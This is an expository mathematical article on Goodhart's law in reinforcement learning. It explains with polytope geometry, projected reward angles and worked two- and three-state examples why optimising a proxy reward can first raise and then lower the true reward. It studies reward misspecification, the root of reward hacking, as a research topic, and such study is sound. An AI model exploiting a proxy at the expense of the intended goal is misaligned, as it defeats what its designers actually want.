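# The geometry of why optimising a proxy reward can lower the true reward

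## Policies as points and rewards as directions

Goodhart's law is an informal principle, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy. Exams are the standard example. Scores track knowledge fairly well when little depends on them, but when enough is at stake, some students find cheating easier than studying, and scores keep rising while knowledge does not.

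Goodhart's law matters in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts, receives a number after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Designers have to supply the function that produces those numbers, but they can rarely write down exactly what they want. The true reward, R0, expresses what they want, while the proxy reward, R1, is what training actually optimises. Goodhart's law predicts how the two scores change with optimisation pressure, meaning how far training has moved the agent from random behaviour towards the behaviour that scores highest on the proxy. As the pressure increases, the proxy score keeps rising, while the true score rises for a while, peaks, and then falls. This rise and fall in the true score is called Goodharting.

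*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023; presented at ICLR 2024) uses geometry to explain why the true reward can rise to a peak and then fall as a proxy is optimised. Each policy, or way of behaving, is a point in a many-sided solid, and each reward is a direction. The true reward can fall when the path of optimisation reaches a face of the solid and has to turn. Most of this geometry comes from linear programming and is older than the paper.

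### Counting visits

The setting is a finite Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states (the situations the agent can be in) and a finite set of actions. A transition function τ(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a starting distribution μ(s) gives the probability of beginning in s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, multiplies a reward received t steps from now by γᵗ, so the discounted sum of rewards over infinitely many steps stays finite.

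A policy π assigns to each state a probability for each action. It is deterministic if it always takes the same action in the same state. The return J(π) is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that the policy collects:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

As a function of the action probabilities, J is awkward. A change of behaviour in one state alters how often the agent reaches all the others, so the probabilities multiply together and the function bends. The remedy is to describe a policy by what it ends up doing rather than by its instructions. The occupancy measure of π is a vector with one entry for each pair of state and action:

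η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Each entry is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less. The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ). (Some papers, *TRAM* (2024) among them, multiply everything by 1 − γ so that the entries add up to 1.)

Suppose an agent acts forever in an environment with one state, three actions and γ = 0.9. Its discounted visits total 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the policy determines each action's share of that total. Always taking the first action gives the vector (10, 0, 0), while choosing uniformly at random gives (3.33, 3.33, 3.33).

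In these coordinates the return becomes simple. Write the expectation at each time step as a sum over state-action pairs, then swap the order of the two sums:

J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) R(s, a) = Σₛ,ₐ η(s, a) R(s, a) = η · R

The return is the dot product of the occupancy measure η and the reward vector. If the three actions in the small case have rewards of 5, 4 and 0, always taking the first gives a return of 50, and choosing uniformly at random gives 30. The dynamics affect the return only through η, which does not depend on the reward, so the return is linear in the reward.

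The change of coordinates loses nothing important, because the policy can be recovered from the vector: π(a | s) = η(s, a) / Σₐ′ η(s, a′). Karwowski and colleagues print this formula with an extra factor of 1 − γ in the numerator, which must be a slip, since the action probabilities would then add up to 1 − γ instead of 1. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives the correct formula. For states that the policy never visits, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined, but behaviour there has no effect on any return.

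### The policy polytope

Not every list of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure. An agent cannot leave a state more often than it arrives there, and this bookkeeping turns out to be the only restriction. Puterman's 1994 textbook on Markov decision processes writes it as the constraints of a linear program, the problem of maximising a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities:

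maximise η · R, subject to

Σₐ η(s′, a) − γ Σₛ,ₐ τ(s, a, s′) η(s, a) = μ(s′) for every state s′

η(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a

The first sum counts the discounted visits to s′, and the second counts only those that come from a transition, so their difference is the probability of starting in s′.

The solutions to these equations are exactly the occupancy measures of policies. To show that every solution is an occupancy measure, take a solution η and compute a policy π from it by the division above. The state totals of η then satisfy "visits = starts + γ × arrivals under π". For γ below 1, the only solution to that system is the visit counts that π produces, so η is the occupancy measure of π.

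Stack the equations into a matrix A, with one row per state and one column per state-action pair, and the achievable set is

Ω = { η : Aη = μ, η ≥ 0 }

Finitely many linear equations and inequalities define this set, and it is bounded because the entries of each point are non-negative and have a fixed sum. It is therefore a polytope, a convex body with flat faces. In the one-state case it is a triangle with corners (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10). A policy lies on a face when some entry η(s, a) is zero, meaning the policy never takes action a in state s or never visits s.

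The corners are the deterministic policies. One half of the claim is that any policy which randomises is a weighted average of deterministic ones, and Karwowski and colleagues prove it by peeling. Start with the occupancy measure η of a policy that randomises somewhere it visits. Choose a deterministic policy that only ever takes actions which η also takes, and call its occupancy measure x. Subtract as large a multiple αx as possible without pushing any entry of η below zero, and rescale what is left:

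y = (η − αx) / (1 − α)

The remainder y has no negative entries, and it satisfies the flow equations, since Ay = (μ − αμ)/(1 − α) = μ. So y is the occupancy measure of some policy, and η = αx + (1 − α)y. Because α was as large as possible, at least one entry that was positive in η is zero in y. We can repeat the same step on y. Each repetition reduces the number of positive entries, so the process must end, and it ends when the remainder is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy.

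Conversely, the point x of any deterministic policy is a corner of Ω. Suppose x were an average of two other points of Ω. No point of Ω has negative entries, so both points must be zero wherever x is zero. Their policies then take the same action as x's policy in every state it visits, so both points equal x, which is a contradiction. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves both directions with a similar argument. The result does not require discounting. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves it for long-run average costs, provided that every policy settles into a single recurring pattern. The match between corners and deterministic policies need not be one to one, because two policies that differ only in a state neither of them visits share a corner. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued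 Markov decision processes* (2025) addresses this complication for processes of fixed length.

A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so every reward has an optimal deterministic policy. Finding it by checking every corner is impractical in all but tiny processes, since ten states with four actions each already allow 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, a little over a million.

The midpoint between two policies' occupancy measures is the occupancy measure produced by tossing a fair coin once at the start and following the chosen policy throughout. Some ordinary policy has the same occupancy measure, but its action probabilities are generally not halfway between those of the two original policies.

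The dimension of Ω comes from counting. The vectors have as many entries as there are state-action pairs, and each state contributes one equation. If the equations are independent, what remains is

(number of states) × (number of actions) − (number of states) = (number of states) × (number of actions − 1)

The rows of A are linearly independent. Suppose a weighted sum of the rows, with one weight Φ(s) per state, were zero. Then Φ(s) would equal γ times the expected value of Φ at the next state, for every state and action. The largest absolute value of Φ would therefore be at most γ times itself. Since γ < 1, Φ must be zero everywhere. Ω has the same dimension as the solution set of the flow equations, provided that the agent can reach every state. The point for the uniformly random policy then has only positive entries, so it can move a small distance in any direction that satisfies the flow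 equations before an entry reaches zero. Skalse and Abate derive the same dimension using a topological argument.

For two states and two actions, the polytope Ω is two-dimensional, even though its vectors have four entries. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) shows that when every policy visits every state, the faces of Ω fit together exactly as those of the set of action probabilities do. That set is a square here, so Ω has four sides.

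### The part of a reward that matters

A reward vector can be drawn as an arrow in the same space as the occupancy measures. Policies with equal return lie on a flat slice perpendicular to this arrow. The set of occupancy measures, Ω, lies in a lower-dimensional flat subspace, and the arrow may have a component perpendicular to that subspace. This component adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it has no effect on how policies compare.

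That idle part has a well-known interpretation. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell studied potential-based shaping, a way of adding hints to a reward without changing which behaviour is best. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, the potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory the additions cancel in pairs:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

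Only the potential of the starting state remains in the sum, and the policy has no influence over that state. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, the negative of the average starting potential, so the ranking of policies stays the same even though the reward vector may look completely different.

In matrix terms, averaged over the next state, the shaping term is the vector −AᵀΦ. That is the link between the two pictures. A direction d lies along the polytope exactly when Ad = 0, because a step in that direction must leave the flow equations intact. For any such d, the dot product of d with AᵀΦ is (Ad) · Φ = 0. Shaping vectors are perpendicular to the polytope, and a count of dimensions (one for each state) shows that they make up everything perpendicular to it. To delete them, multiply the reward by

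M = I − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because the rows of A are independent. Two checks confirm that M does what it should: M applied to AᵀΦ gives AᵀΦ − AᵀΦ = 0, and M applied to a direction d with Ad = 0 gives back d. The vector MR is the projected reward.

In the one-state case, A is the row (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and M subtracts the average from each entry. The reward (5, 4, 0) becomes (2, 1, −3), and so does (105, 104, 100), which is the same reward with a bonus of 100 for every action. With several states, the adjustment differs from state to state, but MR is still a shaped version of R, with the potential chosen to make the vector as short as possible.

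The formula is exact, but Karwowski and colleagues found that it takes too much computation for processes with many states. They designed, but did not implement, an alternative that searches for the right potential by optimisation.

### The angle between two rewards

How far apart are a proxy and the truth? The straight-line distance between the two reward vectors is a poor answer. Doubling a reward moves it a long way and changes no preference, while a tiny reward and its negative lie close together and rank all policies in opposite orders. The projected angle avoids both problems. It is the angle between MR0 and MR1:

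cos θ = (MR0 · MR1) / (‖MR0‖ ‖MR1‖)

The rewards (5, 4, 0) and (105, 104, 100) are about 35 degrees apart as raw vectors and 0 degrees apart after projection. The rewards (5, 4, 0) and (4, 5, 0) disagree about the best action but agree about the worst, and they are about 22 degrees apart after projection. Rewards with opposite rankings are 180 degrees apart.

The projected angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike. Suppose first that it is zero. Then MR1 = c·MR0 for some positive number c. For any two policies the difference of their occupancy measures, η − η′, is a direction along the polytope, so projection does not affect its dot product with a reward:

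J1(π) − J1(π′) = (η − η′) · MR1 = c (η − η′) · MR0 = c [J0(π) − J0(π′)]

The two differences have the same sign, whichever policies are under comparison.

If the angle θ is greater than zero, R0 and R1 rank some policies differently. Let u0 and u1 be the projected rewards scaled to length 1, and let d = u0 − u1, which is parallel to the polytope. The dot product of d with u0 is 1 − cos θ, which is positive, and its dot product with u1 is cos θ − 1, which is negative. The uniformly random policy lies on none of the walls of Ω, so a small enough step from it along d stays inside Ω. This step leads to a policy with a higher return than the random one under R0 and a lower return under R1.

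If a projected reward is the zero vector, every policy has the same return and there is no direction from which to measure an angle. For this case, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) mention in *STARC* the convention that two zero vectors are at angle zero and a zero vector is at 90 degrees to any nonzero vector.

Skalse and Abate prove an algebraic counterpart. Two rewards order all policies identically if and only if one can be transformed into the other by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and what they call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the expected reward the same. S′-redistribution doesn't change the reward vector used here, because a vector indexed by state and action already averages over outcomes.

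The angle belongs to a wider family of distances, the STARC metrics (for "standardised reward comparison"), which Skalse and colleagues define by a recipe. Strip out shaping and redistribution with a linear map, divide the result by its length, and measure the distance between what remains. With M as the map and ordinary length as the yardstick, two rewards at angle θ end up 2 sin(θ/2) apart, which is the angle itself up to a factor between 2/π and 1. All members of the family are zero for exactly the same pairs of rewards, and all of them bound the harm that a proxy can do. If a change from policy πA to policy πB does not lower the proxy return, then

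J0(πA) − J0(πB) ≤ U × (max J0 − min J0) × d(R0, R1)

where d is the distance and U is a constant that depends on the environment but not on the two rewards. There is a matching bound from below: some change of policy that the proxy permits costs at least a fixed fraction of the same product. So within one environment a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. How small is small enough depends on U, and nothing in the theorem keeps U modest.

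Earlier distances lack these guarantees. EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, cancels shaping but is designed to ignore how the environment moves from state to state. Skalse and colleagues show that it gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the loss in this sense. They also compared distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random processes with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and the true return lost by optimising the wrong reward was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC metric with the same normalisation. That metric removed shaping with a map other than M, so the result supports STARC metrics in general more than the projected angle in particular.

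Projection preserves differences in return, and only differences. Karwowski and colleagues write J(π) = η · MR, but for the matrix above the correct statement is

J(π) = η · MR + constant

with the same constant for every policy. In the one-state case, always taking the first action returns 50 under the reward (5, 4, 0) and 20 under its projection (2, 1, −3), while always taking the third returns 0 and −30. The gap is 50 both times, but the level has moved by 30. One could keep the levels by projecting onto a space with one more dimension, the one that also contains the line from the origin to the polytope. Then a bonus of 100 for every action would change the angle, and the theorem about rankings would fail. A ratio of two returns therefore means nothing after projection, and neither does the sign of a single return. A scale on which the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1 is immune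 to the problem, since the constant cancels, and Karwowski and colleagues put returns on that scale before they measure how far the true one falls.

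## Two choices, three rewards and a turn at the wall

A process with a two-dimensional polytope is small enough to follow an optimisation path from start to finish by hand. Suppose every episode starts in state X or state Y, each with probability 1/2. The agent takes one of two actions, collects a reward, and the episode ends. (Setting γ = 0 in the earlier definitions has the same effect, since only the first reward then counts.) Let p be the probability of the first action in X and q the probability of the first action in Y. The occupancy measure has four entries:

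p/2, (1 − p)/2, q/2, (1 − q)/2

Since p and q vary independently from 0 to 1, the polytope Ω is a square. Equal changes in p and q move the occupancy vector the same distance in perpendicular directions, so plotting p horizontally and q vertically preserves all angles.

The true reward pays 3 for the first action in X and −1 for the first action in Y. The second action pays 0 in both states. The true return is therefore

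J0 = (3p − q)/2

Its highest value is 1.5, at p = 1 and q = 0, and its lowest is −0.5, at the opposite corner.

Two proxies, A and C, also give 0 for the second action. Proxy A gives 3 for the first action in X and 1 for the first action in Y, so it has the wrong sign in Y. Proxy C gives 1 and −3. Both signs are right, but it gives the choice in Y three times the weight of the choice in X, which is the reverse of the true weighting.

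Subtracting the average reward in each state gives the projected rewards. The true reward becomes (1.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5), proxy A becomes (1.5, −1.5, 0.5, −0.5), and proxy C becomes (0.5, −0.5, −1.5, 1.5). All three have squared length 5. The true reward's dot product with proxy A is 4, so the cosine of the projected angle is 0.8 and the angle is 36.9 degrees. With proxy C, the dot product is 3, the cosine is 0.6 and the angle is 53.1 degrees. In the drawing, the arrows for the true reward, proxy A and proxy C point along (3, −1), (3, 1) and (1, −3) respectively.

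### Following the two proxies

We start at the uniformly random policy, p = q = 1/2, in the middle of the square, and apply steepest ascent on the proxy. Nothing restricts movement inside the square, so the path runs parallel to the proxy's arrow. Under proxy A, p rises three times as fast as q, so when p has risen by 1/2 to its limit of 1, q has risen by 1/6 to 2/3. The path is now at the right-hand wall and can't go further right, but a higher q still increases the proxy reward, so the path turns and runs straight up the wall to the corner p = q = 1.

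Under proxy C, q falls three times as fast as p rises. The path reaches the bottom wall at p = 2/3 and then runs along it to the right, ending at p = 1 and q = 0.

| Point on the path | p | q | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A, start | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Proxy A, at the wall | 1 | 2/3 | 1.83 | 1.17 |
| Proxy A, end | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Proxy C, start | 1/2 | 1/2 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
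| Proxy C, at the wall | 2/3 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Proxy C, end | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Proxy A produces Goodharting. On a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, the true return rises from 0.5 to 0.83, then falls to 0.75, a drop height of 0.08. Fully optimising proxy A still beats acting at random, but it is worse than stopping at the wall. Proxy C is further from the true reward than proxy A, yet the true return rises throughout optimisation and ends at its maximum.

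The two states contribute separately to the return, so the fall can be traced to Y. On the first stretch under proxy A, the improvement in X adds 0.75 to the true return and the deterioration in Y subtracts 0.08. The loss in Y begins at the first step, but the gain in X outweighs it. At the wall, X can improve no further. The only way left to raise the proxy return is to take the first action more often in Y, where the proxy has the wrong sign, so the true return loses another 0.17. Proxy C is wrong only about how much each choice matters, which doesn't affect where the path ends once both choices can be pushed to their limits.

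Without walls, optimising either proxy would never lower the true return. The proxy and true returns are both linear, so along an endless straight path that raises the proxy return, the true return would either rise forever or fall from the first step.

### Turning the proxy through every angle

The square is small enough that we can check every proxy direction within 90 degrees of the true reward, starting from the middle each time. Let φ be the direction of the proxy's arrow, measured anticlockwise from the horizontal. The true reward's arrow points at −18.4 degrees.

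For φ between −90 and 0 degrees, the proxy return, like the true return, rises with p and falls with q. The path ends at the true optimum, and the true return never falls along it. These proxies can be as much as 71.6 degrees from the true reward.

On the other side of the true reward, the proxy can turn far less before the final true return drops. Once φ exceeds 0 degrees, which is only 18.4 degrees from the true reward, the proxy increases with q, so the final policy jumps to the upper right corner and the final true return falls from 1.5 to 1.0. For φ between 0 and 45 degrees, the path meets the right-hand wall below the corner and then climbs it, which lowers the true return by (1 − tan φ)/4. Proxy A has tan φ = 1/3, so this loss is the 0.17 in the table.

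By this formula, the fall is largest, close to 0.25, for proxies just past the threshold, and it shrinks as the proxy gets further from the true reward. At φ = 45 degrees, which is 63.4 degrees from the true reward, the path runs directly into the corner and there is no fall. Steeper proxies meet the top wall first and then move to the right along it, which also raises the true return. They end at the same corner as proxy A, with a true return of 1.0, but no Goodharting occurs because the true return was never higher along the way. A drop height of zero therefore does not mean that the proxy led to a good policy, because the drop height compares the end of a path only with the best point on that path and ignores better policies elsewhere in the polytope.

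Between −90 and −108.4 degrees, the proxy slightly rewards a lower p. The true return rises as the path first descends almost vertically, then falls as the path moves left along the bottom wall. The path ends at p = q = 0 with a true return of 0, below the random policy's 0.5.

The true return therefore rises and then falls when the proxy is 18.4 to 63.4 degrees from the true reward on one side, or 71.6 to 90 degrees on the other, so no single angle separates the safe proxies from the harmful ones.

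### The condition for a fall at a wall

The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. Let u0 and u1 be the projected true reward and the projected proxy, each scaled to length 1, with an angle θ between them. As long as the path stays away from the walls, a step of length ℓ goes in the direction u1 and changes the true return by

ℓ × ‖MR0‖ × cos θ

This is positive for any θ below 90 degrees, so the true return must rise until the first wall, however poor the proxy is otherwise. Karwowski and colleagues also claim a gain at exactly 90 degrees in their appendix, but this is a small error because the true return then stays constant. Under proxy A, the first stretch has length √5/6 in occupancy space, ‖MR0‖ is √5 and cos θ is 0.8. The product of these three is 0.67, which is the gain in true return from 0.5 to 1.17.

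When the path hits a wall, the relevant direction is the wall's outward normal n, a vector of length 1 that lies along the polytope's flat space, perpendicular to the wall, and points out of the polytope. Write ψ for the angle between the proxy and this normal. A small ψ means that the proxy points almost straight into the wall. Steepest ascent has to drop the part of u1 that points outwards and keep the rest:

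v = u1 − (u1 · n) n = u1 − cos ψ · n

Whether the true return now rises or falls depends on the sign of u0 · v. Let ω be the angle between the true reward and the normal. Then

u0 · v = u0 · u1 − cos ψ (u0 · n) = cos θ − cos ψ cos ω

The true return falls along the wall exactly when

cos θ < cos ψ cos ω

This condition depends on three angles, and a designer can know at most two of them. The designer knows the proxy, and can calculate ψ if the wall is also known. An estimate of the proxy's quality gives θ, or a bound on it. But ω depends on the direction of the true reward, which the designer could not write down.

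It is still possible to say something without ω. A cosine is never greater than 1, so a fall requires cos θ < cos ψ, which for these angles means

θ > ψ

The wall can be harmful only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward exceeds the angle between the proxy and the wall's normal. Karwowski and colleagues reach this condition by inspecting diagrams.

The converse holds only in a weaker form. Whenever θ exceeds ψ, some true reward at angle θ from the proxy falls at the wall, but it need not be the one the designers have. Rotating the proxy's arrow by θ directly away from the direction of travel v, in the plane that contains both, gives such a reward. The proxy makes an angle of 90° − ψ with v, so the rotated arrow makes an angle of 90° − ψ + θ. This exceeds 90° when θ is greater than ψ, so the return under the rotated reward falls.

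Both proxies in the square show the difference. Proxy A meets the right-hand wall, whose normal points along the p axis, at ψ = 18.4 degrees. Its θ is 36.9 degrees, so a fall in the true return is possible. The true reward is also 18.4 degrees from the normal, but on the other side. The exact test gives 0.8 on the left and 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9 on the right, so the true return does fall.

A different true reward, which gives 1.8 for the first action in X and 2.6 for the first action in Y, is also 36.9 degrees from proxy A, but on the opposite side. With the same proxy and wall, its return rises from 1.1 to 1.77 at the wall, then to its maximum of 2.2 at the corner. Someone who knew only proxy A and the angle could not tell the two cases apart.

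Proxy C also meets the bottom wall at ψ = 18.4 degrees. Its θ of 53.1 degrees exceeds ψ by an even wider margin, but the true return keeps rising because the true reward is 71.6 degrees from the wall's normal. In the exact test, 0.6 is greater than 0.95 × 0.32 = 0.3. The wall is again harmful for another reward at the same angle to proxy C, with values −1.8 and −2.6. The return under that reward rises from −1.1 to −0.6 at the wall, then falls to −0.9.

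In two dimensions only two directions lie at a given angle from the proxy, so at a wall with θ greater than ψ at least one of the two rewards falls. In three dimensions the rewards at angle θ form a circle around the proxy. Write the true reward as cos θ · u1 + sin θ · w, where w is a sideways direction of length 1, and let e be the sideways direction in which the path turns. The condition for a fall becomes

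w · e < −tan ψ / tan θ

With the angles of proxy A, the right-hand side is −4/9, and about 35 percent of the circle satisfies the inequality. This share shrinks quickly in more dimensions, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. In a polytope with 100 dimensions, fewer than one in ten thousand of the rewards at 36.9 degrees would decrease at a wall with ψ = 18.4 degrees. However, this figure is for a single wall, and a path through a large polytope can meet many. It also assumes that the error in the proxy points in a random direction. If a designer leaves out something that matters, the error is systematic, and the walls may be placed where it makes the true reward decrease.

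When ω is unknown, a guarantee must treat every wall with ψ below θ as dangerous. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues starts from this requirement, so a rule of this kind would stop proxy C at the bottom wall, with a true return of 1.0, and forgo the remaining 0.5.

### The two-state process in the paper

Karwowski and colleagues illustrate the turn with a process that also has two states and two actions, but in which the agent keeps moving between the states. The discount factor is 0.9 and both states are equally likely at the start. They sampled three reward functions, named the first one R0 and treated it as the true reward, and trained policies on each of them:

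| State and action | R0 | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state, first action | 0.170 | 0.248 | 0.325 |
| First state, second action | 0.228 | 0.196 | 0.165 |
| Second state, first action | 0.538 | 0.467 | 0.396 |
| Second state, second action | 0.064 | 0.089 | 0.114 |

They did not use steepest ascent here. They used maximum-entropy training, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward:

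R(s, a) + α H(π(s))

H is the Shannon entropy of the action probabilities in state s. It is zero when the policy always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. When α is large, the bonus dominates and the best policy is close to uniformly random. As α shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches the optimal policy for R. Karwowski and colleagues define optimisation pressure as λ = e^(−α), which runs from 0 to 1. They compute the policy at 30 evenly spaced pressures between 0.01 and 0.99, which correspond to values of α from about 4.6 down to 0.01.

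The square shows what this kind of training does to a sharp turn. With a single decision per episode, the best policy for proxy A has a simple form:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−3/α)), q = 1 / (1 + e^(−1/α))

At low pressure both probabilities move away from 1/2 in proportion to the rewards, three to one, so the path leaves the centre in the direction of steepest ascent. Later it bends upwards and approaches the corner without touching the wall. The true return peaks at α = 0.76, or λ = 0.47, where p is 0.98 and q is 0.79. The peak is 1.08, compared with 1.17 for steepest ascent, and the final value is 1.0 in both cases. The true return therefore still rises and then falls, but the drop is less than half as large. A policy that never reaches a wall can still get close enough to use up nearly all the gains on which the proxy and the true reward agree.

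In the paper's decision process, training on R2 first raises the true return and then lowers it. In the two-dimensional polytope, the training path turns near the edge and ends at a deterministic policy in a different corner from the true optimum. Karwowski and colleagues attribute this to the angle between the two rewards, writing that the optimal policy changes from one corner to the other once the angle passes a critical threshold.

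However, they describe the two proxies the wrong way round, saying that the angle between R0 and R1 is larger than the angle between R0 and R2. This cannot be right, because each entry of R1 in the reward tables is, up to rounding, the average of the corresponding entries of R0 and R2. In the first row, for instance, 0.170 and 0.325 average to 0.2475, and R1 is printed as 0.248. Projection is linear, so the projected R1 is the midpoint of the other two projected rewards and its arrow lies between theirs. Whatever the transition probabilities are, the angle from R0 to R2 is therefore the angle from R0 to R1 plus the angle from R1 to R2, which makes R2 the more distant proxy. The same error appears in both the October 2023 version by Karwowski and colleagues and the conference version. Once corrected, the example fits the explanation it is meant to support, since the proxy that causes the fall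 is the one further from the true reward.

R0, R1 and R2 lie on one line, which also explains the talk of a critical threshold. The threshold is the angle at which the optimal policy switches corner as a proxy moves along that line away from the true reward. It depends on the line. In the square, a proxy moving from the true reward towards proxy A crosses a threshold at 18.4 degrees, while a proxy moving towards proxy C reaches C without crossing one.

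The reward tables show that the switch occurs in the first state, because the corners for R0 and R2 can't differ in the second. In the second state, the first action's reward is so much higher than the second's that the first action is optimal under all three rewards, for any transition probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, the range in the paper's diagram. The margin is smallest under R2, where the second action gives 0.282 less reward immediately and can make up at most 0.17 of that through a better chance of being in the second state again, where rewards are higher.

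There the second action is optimal under the true reward, while the first is optimal under R2. The opposite switch cannot happen. R2 is lower for the second action than for the first, so the second could be optimal under R2 only if it led to the second state more often. The true reward is already higher for the second action, so that action would then be optimal under the true reward too.

As in the square, the true reward and R2 agree about the choice that makes the larger difference to immediate reward, in the second state, and conflict over the choice in the first. The immediate reward in a single state can mislead when the process continues. In the first state, R1 also gives more for the first action, 0.248 against 0.196, but training on R1 can still end at the true optimum if the second action leads to the higher-reward state often enough to make up the difference.

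## A three-state process and the path along the boundary

In the square, the optimisation path turned once before reaching a corner. Larger processes have more walls, and the true return can start falling at any wall the path meets.

### Permitted directions and steepest ascent

A direction t is permitted at an occupancy measure η if the path can move at least a small distance along t without leaving Ω. Written as a set, the permitted directions are

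T(η) = { t : ‖t‖ = 1, and η + λt lies in Ω for some λ > 0 }

Karwowski and colleagues call this the cone of tangents and take the definition from Denel, Fiorot and Huard (1981), in *The steepest-ascent method for the linear programming problem*. (Strictly, the cone contains all positive multiples of these arrows, and fixing the length at 1 keeps one arrow for each direction.) An arrow t is permitted exactly when it lies along the polytope (At = 0) and doesn't push a zero entry of η below zero (t(s, a) ≥ 0 wherever η(s, a) = 0). In the interior of Ω no entry is zero, so only the first condition matters.

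Steepest ascent picks the permitted direction t with the largest slope t · R1, which is the proxy return gained per unit of distance. It follows that direction as far as Ω allows, then picks again. The process stops when no permitted direction has a positive slope, which happens only at an optimum. If some policy had a higher proxy return, the straight line towards it would lie inside Ω, because Ω is convex, and the proxy return would rise along it.

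*The Steepest Descent Gravitational Method for Linear Programming* (Chang and Murty, 1989) pictures this process as a heavy drop of liquid falling inside a polyhedron, with gravity pulling in the direction of improvement. The drop falls straight until a face blocks it. The face pushes back, and the drop rolls along it until another face blocks it.

The picture also gives a way of computing the direction. Let n₁, …, nₖ be the outward normals of the walls that the path is touching. Each wall can push back with any force from zero upwards, so subtract the combination of pushes that comes closest to cancelling the pull:

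v = MR1 − (c₁n₁ + … + cₖnₖ), with every c ≥ 0 and v as short as possible

The path moves along v, and its slope is the length of v, because v is perpendicular to the subtracted part. If v is zero, the walls cancel the pull completely and the path has reached the optimum. When only one wall is in the way, the calculation is the same as in the square.

The direction changes only when a new wall blocks the way, so the path is a chain of straight segments. Chang and Murty's drop has a small radius, so its centre follows the steepest path through a polytope whose walls have all moved inwards by that radius. *Complexity of the gravitational method for linear programming* (2001) treats a particle with no width, which stays on the surface once it lands.

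### The slope falls at every turn

Karwowski and colleagues prove that the slope never increases from one segment to the next. Suppose it did not fall at some turn. Let the segment before the turn have length ℓ₁ and slope g₁, and the segment after it length ℓ₂ and slope g₂, with g₂ ≥ g₁. Now go straight from the beginning of the first segment to the end of the second, a distance D. The shortcut stays inside Ω because Ω is convex, and it collects the same proxy return:

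g₁ℓ₁ + g₂ℓ₂ ≥ g₁(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) > g₁D

The last step holds because a straight line is shorter than a bent path. Dividing by D shows that the shortcut's slope is greater than g₁. But the shortcut was a permitted direction at the start of the first segment, so steepest ascent would have taken it instead. The slope therefore has to fall.

This version is slightly stronger than theirs because the bend rules out equal slopes, which they allow. In linear programming, Chang and Murty had already proved the strict version for the drop, and Zhang, in *Topics in linear, dynamic and multi-objective optimization*, had proved it for a point particle.

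The path therefore has finitely many segments, because each set of touching walls determines one v and so one slope, and a slope that always falls can't repeat. The number of segments may still be very large. *Complexity of the gravitational method for linear programming* finds that the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the linear program, though that is a worst case over all linear programs. For policy polytopes, we can get a lower limit on the number of segments by counting zero entries. If every policy visits every state, a deterministic policy's point has (number of states) × (number of actions − 1) zero entries. The random policy has none, and barring ties each segment ends by adding one zero entry. Ten states with four actions each therefore require at least 30 segments, and the agent still acts at random in at least one state on all of them.

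The path also has to stay on the boundary after it reaches its first wall. If it returned to the interior, no wall would constrain it, and it would move parallel to MR1 with slope ‖MR1‖. That is the largest possible slope, and the path's slope fell below it at the first wall.

This answers a reader of Karwowski and colleagues' forum summary of their work, who asked whether a path could follow a wall for a while and then run parallel to the proxy. It can't, because the slope would have to increase.

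A weaker version of the reader's story is possible, because the path can leave one wall if it is pressing against another. Suppose an episode starts in room X or room Y with equal probability. In X the agent can leave, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or walk to Y, which gives no reward. In Y a good action gives a reward of 2, a bad action gives −1, and either ends the episode. The initial policy walks from X to Y one time in fifty and acts at random in Y.

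A visit to Y is worth only 0.5 at first, less than leaving, so steepest ascent reduces the probability of walking to zero. By then the good action in Y has a probability of 0.65. The path follows the "never walk" wall until the agent always takes the good action. A visit to Y is now worth 2, so the path leaves that wall and follows the "never take the bad action" wall until the agent always walks. The slopes along the three segments of the path are 2.14, 2.12 and 0.58. An action's probability can therefore rise again after reaching zero.

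### What later turns put at risk

As the slope falls, the path turns further from the proxy's direction. A segment at angle β to MR1 has slope ‖MR1‖ cos β, so β must grow at each turn. The true return falls along a segment when the true reward is more than 90 degrees from the direction of travel. A true reward at angle θ from the proxy is at most θ + β from that direction, so the true return can fall only if θ + β exceeds 90 degrees. As β grows, smaller errors in the proxy can therefore make the true return fall.

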